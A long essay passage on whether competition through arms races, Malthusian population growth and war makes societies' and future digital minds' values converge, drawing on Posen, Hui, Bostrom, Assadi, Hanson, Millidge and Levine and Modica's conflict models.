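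Barry Posen's 1993 article *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* connects imitation more closely to values. Posen studied how Prussia borrowed from Napoleon's army after losing to it at Jena in 1806, and how France borrowed from Prussia's after losing to it in 1870. He argued that a mass army needs soldiers who will fight without constant supervision, so states that wanted one had reason to spread nationalism. In a passage quoted in *War and Nationalism* (2015), he wrote that the first mass army "depended ultimately upon a political revolution" whose ideology stressed the equality of all Frenchmen. A rival that wanted such an army might have to adopt some of that ideology too.

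Avant objects in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) that states had another option. Small professional armies that included foreign mercenaries also won wars, as Britain's did against Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal. Prussia's defeats in 1806 did not prove that citizen armies were superior, either. At Auerstedt, the Prussians outnumbered the French by almost two to one and lost largely because of bad leadership. Avant argues that states were more likely to adopt citizen armies when they had suffered a defeat and their ruling coalition was split or indifferent. France, Prussia and Britain therefore adopted them at different times and in different forms. Prussia's army became the model for other states once it started winning.

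If Avant is right, competition can make states alike without having selected the best way to fight. They copy whatever the latest winner was doing, including things that had little to do with its victory. That is bad for averaging, since an accident in one country can spread to all of them. But the winner they copy could also be a state with decent institutions.

Resende-Santos (2007) tested Waltz's idea outside Europe, in a book on how Argentina, Brazil and Chile built modern armies. Germany's victory over France in 1870–71 impressed all three. In a review quoted in *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall credits the book with showing how much they were responding to threats from one another. Chile began its reforms during its war with Peru and Bolivia, when it feared that Argentina would attack next. Argentina relied on its old army for another decade,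 then set out to match Chile. Resende-Santos says in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* that money was not the only reason for the delay. Brazil was the slowest. Civilians there distrusted the army, and the national government was too weak to stop the states from blocking compulsory military service.

The three armies did not all follow the Prussian model. *O Exército Brasileiro e a Emulação dos Modelos Francês e Estaduniense* (2016) traces how Brazil's army copied French and American models. Even in Chile, the government rejected the first measures of its German adviser, Emil Körner, in its plans of the late 1880s, according to Ibarrola Zamora's *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra*. These cases support Waltz's claim that a threatening neighbour makes a state look abroad for a model. They also show that domestic politics can delay the copying for decades and affect which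 model a state chooses.

### How China's Warring States copied one another

The most complete case of convergence comes from ancient China, where several large states fought for supremacy from the fifth century BC until Qin conquered the rest in 221 BC. The state of Wei provided an early model for reform. Carlin recounts in *Li Kui and the Advent of Legalism* that Marquis Wen of Wei appointed Li Kui chief minister in the late fifth century. Li Kui chose officials for their ability rather than their birth, recorded their performance, and drew up a comprehensive penal code. Most of the other states followed Wei's example. Wu Qi, a commander who had served Wei, carried similar reforms to the southern state of Chu.

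Qin was a weak state on the western edge of this system and had lost valuable territory to Wei. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes how Qin began its own reforms in 356 BC, borrowing heavily from Wei. Shang Yang, who designed the reforms, had previously served there. Qin removed the nobility from government and built a hierarchy of officials that reached down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man and then taxed nearly everything above subsistence, which by one estimate took almost two thirds of what a household produced. It conscripted all men, rewarded victory with land, honours and servants, and punished desertion or defeat with penalties including torture and death.

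None of this was entirely new, but Qin did it more thoroughly than anyone else. Its conduct abroad also changed. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and Qin started 11 of them. Qin started 51 of the 95 such wars between 356 and 221 BC, and won 47 of the wars it started. It bribed foreign officials, broke agreements, and killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover.

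Qin's rivals had adopted many of the same reforms, and Zhao created an independent cavalry in 307 BC, but they used their new strength largely against one another. In 27 of the 95 wars, some of the six states that Qin later conquered fought each other. By 284 BC, when Qin had become the obvious threat to everyone, all of them except Zhao had suffered crushing defeats and were too weak to catch up. In their last struggles, they mobilised men, women and teenagers. Conquest, the process that David Levine and Salvatore Modica's model of war between societies describes, had replaced copying. Averaging had failed completely by 221 BC, because the most thoroughly militarised state ruled everyone.

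Not all the reforms were harsh, because rulers who needed peasants to fight had to offer them something in return. Hui describes three such bargains in a later chapter, *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*. Peasants received land, several states published law codes meant to bind rulers as well as subjects, and thinkers could speak freely because states competed for talented advisers. The followers of the philosopher Mencius argued that a tyrant was no true ruler and that people could rightfully kill him. The states' institutions became more alike even as their thinkers disagreed about almost everything.

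Similar pressure had different results in Europe. From the late fifteenth century, the kings of France and their Habsburg rivals paid for their wars by hiring mercenaries, borrowing more than they could sustain and selling public offices. Hui argues that these expedients weakened both sides but still spread to other states through competition. When fighting one another, European rulers also never slaughtered defeated armies as Qin did. Shared norms may explain part of this, but Hui points out that the rulers also needed defeated states as allies, and that they did use brutal tactics against colonised peoples. Their restraint may therefore owe as much to circumstances as to values.

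### A weapon that only one superpower gave up

The Cold War superpowers moved apart on biological weapons. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons and limit its research to defence. The country then destroyed its stockpile. In 1972, both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of such weapons. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

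The incentives of the security dilemma did not apply to Washington in this case. The United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it lost little by going without biological ones. Officials also doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle, and worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues had assumed the Americans still had a programme and were only hiding it better.

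Secrecy helped to keep the two countries' policies different, since the United States could not match a programme whose size it did not know. The case is weak evidence that values can stay different under pressure, because America's reasons were largely strategic and both countries went on building nuclear arsenals that could destroy each other's cities. But it shows that a power with enough security from another source can refuse a particular weapon without losing the wider contest.

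### From shared policies to shared values

An arms race can undermine averaging in the long run only if it changes what powers want as well as what they do. This could happen in stages. A state builds institutions for the race and promotes the people who run them well. Schools and propaganda then teach the public to support the effort. Eventually people may come to value strength or victory for its own sake.

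There is good evidence that the institutions can outlive their original purpose. Qin's first emperor had no rival states left to fight after 221 BC, but he kept the conscription, forced labour and heavy taxes, and used them to expand in several directions at once. His dynasty collapsed in rebellion within 15 years. In South America, civilian governments introduced the military reforms, which made armies strong enough to deter neighbours but also to interfere at home. Kirkendall notes that one long-term result was weaker civilian authority over the armed forces.

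There is less evidence about promotion. Wei and Qin promoted people who were good at war and administration, and Hui notes that the French Revolution's principle of promotion by merit allowed Napoleon to rise. But a talented general may still want peace, and none of these studies compares the aims of people who were promoted with those of people who were passed over. People who enjoy the contest plausibly work harder at it and so rise faster. If so, a state's leadership could become more warlike even if no individual's views changed.

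Education has better support. France's defeat in 1870 strengthened the campaign for universal schooling, and a law of 1881 abolished fees in all public elementary schools. In *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars*, Alesina, Reich and Riboni formally model why rulers might react to war this way. In their model, as armies grow, governments switch from mercenaries to conscripts, who must be willing to fight. To win their support, the elite takes less for itself, provides more public services and makes the population's culture more uniform. It can teach people to love their own nation or to hate the enemy.

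These two lessons have different implications for agential suffering risk. A population that has learned to hate an out-group might support cruelty long after a war, while one that has gained schools and public services might be kinder than before. But those benefits depend on rulers needing their people, and a state that could fight with machines would have much less reason to offer its population anything.

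The last stage, in which means become ends, is familiar in individuals. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people first want money for what it can buy and often end up wanting it for itself, and he thought the same of power and fame. Showing that this happens to whole societies is much harder, because a state that keeps arming may still be doing so out of fear.

China's history after the fall of Qin suggests that the change can be at least partly reversed. The Han dynasty kept Qin's centralised administration and much of its law, but Emperor Wen abolished punishment by mutilation in 167 BC, and later emperors made Confucianism the official teaching. The Han could relax partly because they had no equal left within China. Powers that kept competing with one another might never get that chance, and any values they had acquired in the race would have much longer to take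 hold.

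## Which values survive when population grows until resources run short?

Powers at peace can still compete through population growth, because they all draw on the same limited resources. In Malthusian competition, populations grow until resources can support no further growth, and groups that reproduce faster or use resources more efficiently then displace the rest. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher incomes would let workers raise more children, whose labour would eventually drive wages back down. Levine and Modica object that war favours societies with resources to spare rather than those with the most people.

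For about two centuries, economies have grown faster than populations, so average incomes have risen. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, attributes this to two conditions that may not last: most people want fewer children than they could have, and humans reproduce slowly. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that income growth may not last either. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that the laws of nature are fixed, so most kinds of task probably have a best method. Once people come close to that method, better technology can add little, and further population growth reduces income per head.

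Settling space would only postpone the problem. Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, through evenly spread stars. After *t* years, its resources are proportional to the volume of a sphere, *t*³. A population that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially, which is eventually faster than any power of *t*. At 1% a year, resources per head rise for about 300 years and then start to fall. Between year 300 and year 3,000, the volume grows a thousandfold and the population more than 400 billion-fold, so resources per head shrink by a factor of nearly half a billion. A growth rate of 0.1% would only delay the peak until about year 3,000.

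### How a small growth advantage takes over

Suppose a group holds 1% of the world and its growth rate exceeds everyone else's by a constant *g* per year. The ratio of its holdings to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) over *t* years. The group holds half the world when e^(*gt*) = 99, which takes ln(99)/*g*, or about 4.6/*g*, years.

| Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | Years to go from 1% to half | Years to go from 1% to 99% |
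|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1 | 460 | 920 |
| 10 | 46 | 92 |

These times don't depend on how fast the world is growing. While total resources are expanding, the slower-growing groups can get richer even as their share falls. Once the total stops growing, a falling share means they have less than before.

Differences in growth also undermine averaging. Ten powers of equal size with independent values start out as ten effective powers. If each grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the next slowest, they count as 9.2 after a century, 4.0 after 500 years, 2.2 after 1,000 and only 1.3 after 2,000, when the fastest-growing power holds 86% of the world. This happens even if no power attacks another or changes its values. If growth is unrelated to values, the outcome is roughly as much of a gamble as having a single ruler. If some values help a power grow, those values are also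 more likely to win.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the differences persist. No state has lasted 4,600 years, and children often abandon their parents' way of life. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposed birth control and whose women had nine children on average. But a community that averages six children per couple will grow only if more than a third of those children stay and keep its customs. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he was unsure whether high-fertility groups would bring back rapid population growth. He recommended a paper in the journal *Demography* which argues that even if parents pass their fertility on to their children, that is not enough to guarantee such growth.

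### Why Bostrom thinks human values are out of equilibrium

Bostrom's argument starts from a mismatch between what people want and what would spread their genes. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few men do, because people evolved to want things such as sex and the company of children, and have little desire to reproduce for its own sake. Many couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support.

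Bostrom expects that selection would close this gap if technology and society stopped changing. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Beliefs that favour large families could spread sooner, through culture. Present human values are therefore out of equilibrium, and they survive because circumstances have changed faster than selection can respond.

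Digital minds could restore the equilibrium much sooner. Bostrom considers uploads, minds made by scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult from the start, so the population might double in days. No economy could keep up with that for long, and a welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income would quickly go bankrupt. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of uploads, gave a similar account on The Jim Rutt Show. He expects factories to make so many uploads that wages fall to near subsistence, where they have been for most of human history.

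Bostrom then describes two ways in which such a society might lose what people care about. In the first, which he calls "mindless outsourcers", uploads learn to separate their mental abilities into modules and trade them. An upload doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts. It can hire another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to run its life. Modules built to a common standard work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages standardisation. Uploads who prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out to those who outsource.

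The remaining structures might be intelligent and enormously productive without being conscious. Bostrom compares them to companies, which most people think have no experiences beyond those of their staff. A world of such structures without staff would have great wealth and nobody to benefit from it. He accepts that the most efficient arrangement might resemble a human mind if, for example, a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it. But human minds evolved under the limits of the brain, and he sees no compelling reason to expect the same design to be best once those limits are gone.

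In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", beings remain conscious but have little worth experiencing. Humour, friendship, art and sport come from tendencies that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in future, the way of life that best helps beings survive and reproduce might be endless repetitive work for tiny gains in some measure of output.

### Could showing off save music and play?

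People and animals were doing many things that look useless long before modern wealth. Biologists explain some of this as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is reliable evidence of health. Music, wit and play might similarly survive among digital minds as evidence of abilities that are hard to observe directly.

Bostrom doubts that we can rely on signalling to preserve what we value. Much of the display in nature attracts mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Advanced minds may also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Lenders today look at bank statements rather than designer suits, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, the mind wouldn't need a song to prove its intelligence. Finally, signalling might preserve only extravagant displays that we wouldn't miss. In the potlatch ceremonies of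 the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

### How people who enjoy their wealth fall behind

Bostrom calls those who stay conscious and keep up such interests "eudaemonic agents". They are at a disadvantage because enjoyment uses up resources. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on what they own. The eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of this income on things they enjoy, so their wealth grows by 4% a year, while a minority reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 5%. This is the one-point gap in the table, so a minority that starts with 1% of the wealth will own half of it after about 460 years, even though the eudaemonic agents get richer throughout.

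Bostrom distinguishes two ways people can be outcompeted: they may lose their resources and die out, or they may survive with a steadily shrinking share. If property rights held perfectly, the second outcome might not be so bad, and efficient rivals could even increase total wealth enough to leave the eudaemonic agents better off. Bostrom still thinks it would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would claim unowned resources in space that others could have put to better use. He also doubts that property rights would hold, since the stronger side could take what it wanted by force or win laws in its favour.

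A power could tax its fitness-maximisers and support its artists, but it would then grow more slowly than powers that did neither. It would have stopped selection at home but not between states, which is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent it. A government that foresaw this might cut its support for the arts long before any rival overtook it, so powers could become alike well before differences in growth made them so.

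Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution will lead to either scenario by default. He aims to undermine the confidence that it must lead somewhere good. The arithmetic supports that modest conclusion, since it shows that whatever raises growth will spread if the advantage lasts, but doesn't show that consciousness or friendship lowers growth.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

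Assadi calls the broader danger an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody who held power before the change would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition, and the people who live in it may be quite happy with it, since competition may have changed what they want.

His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When farmers and hunter-gatherers fought over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers. No one could have stopped the process, because Stone Age people could not coordinate across the world.

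Assadi acknowledges in the interview that nobody left memoirs explaining why they became farmers, and calls the account a plausible big picture. If the account is right, competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off for a very long time. But the account is weaker evidence that competition makes values uniform. Farming societies converged on a way of producing food that was compatible with many different values, and they later differed enormously in religion, law and how they treated the weak.

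Assadi gives two reasons why a future evolutionary change might be harder to escape. Agriculture eventually gave way to industry, but if technology stops advancing, the practices that suit its final state could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change values directly, so that people who later gain the power to choose no longer want what their ancestors wanted. On this view, the modern world's freedom may not last, because it depends on rapid technological change altering which practices succeed before selection can spread any one set of them everywhere.

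"Value erosion", a term from the researcher Allan Dafoe, is the possibility that such a future would permanently lose most of its potential value. Assadi takes this possibility seriously because being competitive is different from being good. Many competitive things are good, but it would be strange if all of them were. If the best possible future is far better than a merely decent one, selecting for competitiveness alone could lead to a future far worse than the best.

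To estimate the chance of an evolutionary future, Assadi looks at three conditions that might prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or such an advantage for defenders that each power can ignore the others. If none of them exists, he thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable. Its probability is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

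His paper gives no number, but in the interview he puts this minimum at "something like one tenth". Multiplying probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would give about that figure, though he doesn't state his own. The true chance could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The estimate also assumes that humanity survives and that no uncontrolled AI seizes power first. A 20% chance that either assumption fails would reduce the estimate from 10% to 8%.

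That tenth is the chance that nobody gets to choose the future, and such a future would not necessarily be terrible. Assadi told Hear This Idea that an evolutionary future would probably be "better than nothing", and that we should try to improve on it if we can without extreme risks. The Malthusian limit is only the point at which population stops growing, and the people living there could in principle be happy.

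### Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson expects competition to continue and to keep changing his descendants' values, and he is largely content with that. He would not think it terrible, for example, if future people communicated entirely in text and lost interest in music. He points out that competition has run for about four billion years without destroying everything worth having. It produced creatures with brains, and he thinks their lives, including those of some hundred billion humans, have on average been worth living. He also credits competition with replacing decayed institutions, and fears that a world government would decay with no rival to replace it.

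In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) makes a similar argument against people who fear the values of future AIs. He was responding to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that by this reasoning we should also fear any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that a creature's past is some guide to what it will want, and that people may have a long time to respond to and reward its behaviour.

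Hanson is right that we can't treat every change of values as a catastrophe, because we would then have to regard most of human history as a series of disasters, and most of us don't. But we can accept the loss of music and still object to the loss of consciousness. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* records an exchange about this between Hanson and a speaker named Katja. She doesn't mind if her favourite foods change, but she wants to keep having food she enjoys. When Hanson asked for an example of a change that worried her, she suggested AIs that just want to make a profit. He replied that people already want profit. But people also want other things, and the AIs in her example want nothing else.

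Hanson predicts that competition will lead our descendants to value reproduction directly and in the abstract. Their values would then be stable, since they would already want whatever selection favours. But their values would also be nearly uniform, leaving little hope that one power among many would care about something else.

The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9% of planets with life, evolution went wrong before any creature could reflect on its origins. Observers would still exist only on the remaining planets, with a long record of success behind them. So we should expect to see a record like ours whether or not evolution usually goes well. Even if we knew the average outcome accurately, we wouldn't know how bad the worst outcomes could be, and those are what averaging is supposed to prevent.

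### Did competition create the values we want to keep?

Beren Millidge gave a more detailed defence of competition in his keynote to the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering the fear that Malthusian competition would turn all AIs into identical power maximisers, a fear he traces to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He argued that nature is already full of Malthusian competition and hasn't produced a single super-organism. Plankton compete fiercely for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are many kinds.

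He gave several reasons for this. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be best at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. The most important reason for averaging is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common. When one species spreads, others evolve to counter it, much as weaker states form an alliance against a conqueror. Suppose a group grows one percentage point a year faster than its rivals when it is rare, but its advantage shrinks as it spreads and disappears once it holds 30% of the world. It will level off at 30%, whereas with a constant advantage it would have passed 99%.

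Frequency-dependent selection could therefore keep many powers in existence, but it might not keep their *values* different. Plankton survive and reproduce in many ways, but selection has shaped all of them to survive and reproduce. Specialised powers could likewise differ greatly in their methods but very little in their ultimate aims, and averaging depends on differences in aims.

Millidge argues that competition can itself produce good aims, because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. A group whose members help one another will usually beat the same number of isolated individuals. In the arms-race game described earlier, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If the partner then arms in every later round, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3 each time. Cheating is therefore a mistake if the players can expect more than one further round on average.

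Millidge argues that affection helps people find allies, anger leads them to punish cheats, and play and curiosity encourage exploration. Many animals have similar drives, so he doubts they depend on anything unique to humans. Cultures then turned these drives into principles such as honour, duty and justice that they could teach each new generation. Liberalism spread in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because it allowed people with different beliefs to work together in large, successful societies.

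On this view, slack, meaning room to behave less competitively and still survive, deserves little credit, though others have supposed that it lets people pursue what they really value. Millidge argues that slack mostly produces drift, because there are many more ways to depart from a successful design than to improve on it. A commenter on the essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* similarly suggests that conquest and rivalry were responsible for much of the spread of the Enlightenment's standards of reasoning, and warns that societies without such pressure can backslide.

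Millidge has a good case that competition gave us the capacity for love and loyalty. But a value can arise for one reason and later extend further for another. Our ancestors may have evolved sympathy because it held small groups together, whereas people today extend it to strangers and animals who can do nothing for them. They can do so because they are rich and fairly safe. Similarly, the Han emperor who abolished mutilation as a punishment had no rival of equal power inside China. Slack may create few new values, but it seems to let people act on the ones they have in ways that would put them at a disadvantage under hard competition.

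Commenters on the published transcript objected that useful cooperation isn't the same as friendship. A strategist who cooperates for advantage will betray a friend as soon as circumstances change, while someone who values the friend for the friend's own sake will stay loyal. Another commenter noted that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is far less encouraging. Millidge conceded that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so systematically, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

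### Minds that can be copied and edited

Millidge's keynote also lists the conditions under which cooperative values evolve. The participants need roughly equal power, since a sufficiently strong agent doesn't need allies. They must have something to gain from trade, the means to communicate, and memories long enough for reputations to matter. They must also be unable to calculate the best response to every situation. Millidge regards rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts for creatures who can't work out when stealing would benefit them. A digital mind that could work this out might cooperate most of the time without such a rule.

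AIs would meet some of these conditions better than people do, because they could exchange thoughts directly, remember every past betrayal and inspect one another for signs of deceit. Millidge thinks they might cooperate so well that their minds would merge, perhaps until only one was left. Merging could still preserve a little of the variety in their values. One commenter described a merged mind that gives 99% of its weight to one party's goal and 1% to the other's, according to their bargaining power. A minority with kind values might get a small share that way, provided it had some bargaining power.

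Selection could act faster on uploads than on human beings because uploads can be copied quickly and each copy starts with exactly the values of the original, whereas children raised as Hutterites can grow up and leave. Suppose one line of uploads doubles every five days and the rest double every ten. If the faster line starts as 1% of the population, it makes up half after 66 days, by which time the total has grown nearly 200-fold. The supply of computers to run the copies would soon limit their growth. Selection would then favour minds that could earn or seize the most hardware over those that simply had the strongest urge to multiply.

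Accurate copying could also protect values by preventing random mutations, but Bostrom notes that minds can still change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules. If a population already contains a few fitness-maximisers, perfect copying will reproduce them too. He thinks there would certainly be some, since at least a few people alive now would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves.

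Editing minds is the bigger change from the past. Evolution could not easily separate a person's useful abilities from the rest of the mind, so the same curiosity that helped our ancestors find food also gave them pleasure in puzzles. A designer who could edit minds might keep the problem-solving and remove the pleasure if it took time away from work. Assadi compares such losses to the disappearance of feet in the ancestors of whales. Millidge's examples show that competition favoured affection and play in creatures that natural selection could change only in small steps, so they are much weaker evidence about minds whose designers can change each part separately.

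Those makers might want to keep the pleasant parts. A comment under Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to domesticated animals. Dog breeders selected for friendliness by refusing to breed from dogs that bit people. Boudry argues that people similarly decide which AI systems to build and release, and that companies rush to correct a chatbot that behaves badly. As long as that remains true, selection will favour whatever the makers and their customers want.

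But AI companies and states also compete with one another, so they can't always select for gentleness. Customers will pay for a pleasant manner in an assistant they talk to every day. They have less reason to pay for it in a system that designs weapons or trades shares out of sight, where a rival's more ruthless product might perform better.

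## Does war between societies reward ruthlessness?

In Malthusian competition, the group that multiplies fastest ends up with most of the resources. But a society that has filled its land with people on the edge of starvation can't spare many of them to fight, and a smaller, richer neighbour may take the land. *Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models how societies evolve when they gain and lose land through conflict. Levine and Modica argue that institutions have spread more often by invasion than by people moving peacefully to better-run places. If so, the institutions that last need not be the ones people would choose to live under.

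### How one society comes to hold all the land

The model divides the world into many identical plots of land, each with its own group of people. The people on any plot can settle into many different stable arrangements, in which nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stayed the same (Nash equilibria). Because people can punish those who break a rule, even wasteful and unpleasant rules can be stable. Plots with compatible arrangements join to form a society.

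Each arrangement produces state power, a single number for the ability to disrupt others and resist disruption. A society's total is the sum over its plots, so size matters as well as wealth. Singapore is richer per head than China but would be much easier to conquer. Societies also differ in whether they are expansionary, meaning that they try to spread. Levine and Modica count conquest, missionary work and trade as ways of spreading.

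In each period, conflict can disrupt at most one plot. The people on that plot then try new arrangements until they settle again, perhaps as part of the society that disrupted them. Weaker societies are more likely to lose plots. An expansionary society always has a substantial chance of disrupting a rival that is no stronger than itself. Inward-looking societies don't disrupt their neighbours, however strong they are themselves.

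The main theorem describes the very long run. If there are enough plots and luck plays only a small part in war, the strongest expansionary society that its members' incentives can sustain controls the system most of the time, regardless of those members' welfare.

The condition about incentives matters because the most powerful arrangement may be unstable. Levine and Modica have in mind "barbarian hordes" such as Tamerlane's, which could overrun their neighbours but lacked durable institutions, so they didn't replace the societies they brought down for long. Inward-looking societies fail for a different reason. One of them might be stronger than any expansionary society, but when it loses a plot of land through bad luck, it doesn't try to win it back, so its losses add up over time.

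The theorem also implies that the long-run success of a society that permits several arrangements depends on the weakest of them. Suppose an expansionary federation accepts some plots that produce 10 units of state power and others that produce 6. Plots can switch between these arrangements without leaving the federation, so at some point most of them may be producing 6. A uniform expansionary society that produces 7 on every plot will do better in the long run. War in this model therefore penalises variety within a society unless all the variants are strong.

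How strongly war favors one society over another depends on how much luck matters. Levine and Modica measure luck by a number ε between 0 and 1. They define an event's "resistance" as the number *r* for which its probability is roughly ε^*r*. They extend the analysis in a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics*, edited by Bisin and Federico (2021). If one dominant society's resistance to losing land exceeds another's by *d*, the first dominates for about 1/ε^*d* times as long as the second. With *d* at 0.5, the stronger society dominates for about twice as long if ε is 0.25, but about a hundred times as long if ε is 0.0001. If luck largely decides battles, the survivors' institutions could vary a good deal.

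### The surplus that pays for armies

State power depends on what Levine and Modica call free resources, the output left after a society has fed its people and met other claims, such as the pay that keeps them working. For the simplest case, *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* (Levine and Modica, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, calculates free resources as the population multiplied by the gap between output per head and subsistence.

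Suppose *n* people live on a plot and each produces 10 − *n*, because crowding makes everyone less productive. Each needs 2 to survive, so the surplus is *n*(8 − *n*).

| Population | Output per head | Total output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

The surplus peaks at a population of 4, half the number the land could keep alive. A society of 8 has nothing left for weapons, while a society of 1 is the richest per head but too small to be strong. Total output is largest at 5, but a society of that size has slightly less to spend on war than a society of 4.

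Better technology can raise output per head even after the population adjusts, contrary to what Malthus expected. If everyone's output doubles, a Malthusian population grows from 8 to 9 and output per head returns to 2. The population size that produces the largest surplus grows only from 4 to 4.5, and output per head rises from 6 to 11. Levine and Modica show that with other production functions, output per head can fall at first and rise later as technology improves, which fits the view that early farmers were poorer than hunter-gatherers.

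Higher output per head does not make people in this model better off than in Malthus's, because the model assumes that the whole surplus goes to state power. In the society of 4, each person produces 6, the state takes 4 for its army, and the person lives on 2, as in the overcrowded society. Levine and Modica make a similar point with a choice between jewellery and swords. People enjoy jewellery and get no pleasure from swords, yet a society that punishes its members for choosing jewellery will conquer one that lets them have it. Similarly, a king who spends his profits on palaces has worse prospects than one who spends them on war.

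### When harsh treatment makes a state stronger

Under the theorem, a cruel arrangement wins only if it produces more state power than a kind one. Levine and Modica describe conditions in which it would. In their example, a state can see whether a worker succeeds but not whether the worker tried. Suppose that trying leaves the worker worse off by the equivalent of 1 unit of output and raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, and that each success produces 1.5 units. Trying then adds only 0.75 units to expected output, which is less than the worker loses, so a society that cared about its workers would not make them try.

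A state that wants an army can do better by punishing everyone who fails. If the punishment is as bad as losing 2, trying saves the worker an expected loss of 1, just enough to make the effort worthwhile. The state pays no wages and collects an average of 1.05 per worker, compared with 0.30 when workers don't try. Three workers in ten still fail and are punished, even though all ten worked hard. Levine and Modica compare the arrangement to slavery enforced with whips.

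Punishment is less useful when failure is weak evidence of low effort, which Levine and Modica think is typical of innovative work. The state then has to reward success as well, and the rewards may use up so much of the gain that it prefers to do without the innovation. Such harshness is therefore most effective in work that is easy to supervise, and whether war favours it depends on whether armies need labourers more than inventors.

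*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) gives a reason to think that the most oppressive state may not be the strongest. In its model, officials build up state power to collect taxes, most of which they keep. Institutions are more "exclusive" when fewer courts and other checks restrain these officials. The level of exclusiveness that maximises state power is at least as high as the level that is best for welfare, and usually higher, so states that win wars tend to overtax their people. But state power falls beyond the level that maximises it, because officials who face almost no restraint need less force to collect taxes and so build less of it.

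All the harshness in these examples is instrumental. A ruler who torments people for its own sake, when this adds nothing to output or obedience, is spending resources on his own pleasure, much as if he were buying jewellery. Under the model, he should eventually lose to a rival who buys swords instead. This could take a long time, since Levine and Modica think societies typically fall only after hundreds of years.

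### How outsiders keep rivals in existence

In the theorem, one society holds all the land most of the time, so there is no averaging across societies. But this result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the stronger of two expansionary societies always has a substantial chance of taking land from the other, and each gain makes the next one easier, the two can't coexist for long. Levine and Modica say their strongest assumption is that a single number can represent a society's strength. If a naval power could beat a land power on the coast but lose to it inland, neither might ever win outright.

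History fits the prediction in some places but not others. By Levine and Modica's count, a single power ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years from 221 BC, and Persia for 84% of the 1,201 years from 550 BC. But India and, after the fall of Rome, continental Europe usually contained several powers. For China, India and Europe together, the share of time under a single power was about 37% in the two millennia before the industrial revolution, according to the chapter in Bisin and Federico's handbook.

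Levine and Modica attribute the exceptions to outsiders who could interfere in a region while seas, mountains or deserts protected them from retaliation. England intervened in continental Europe for centuries, usually on the weaker side, and Central Asian invaders interfered in India. In their model, strong enough outsiders can prevent any society from dominating permanently.

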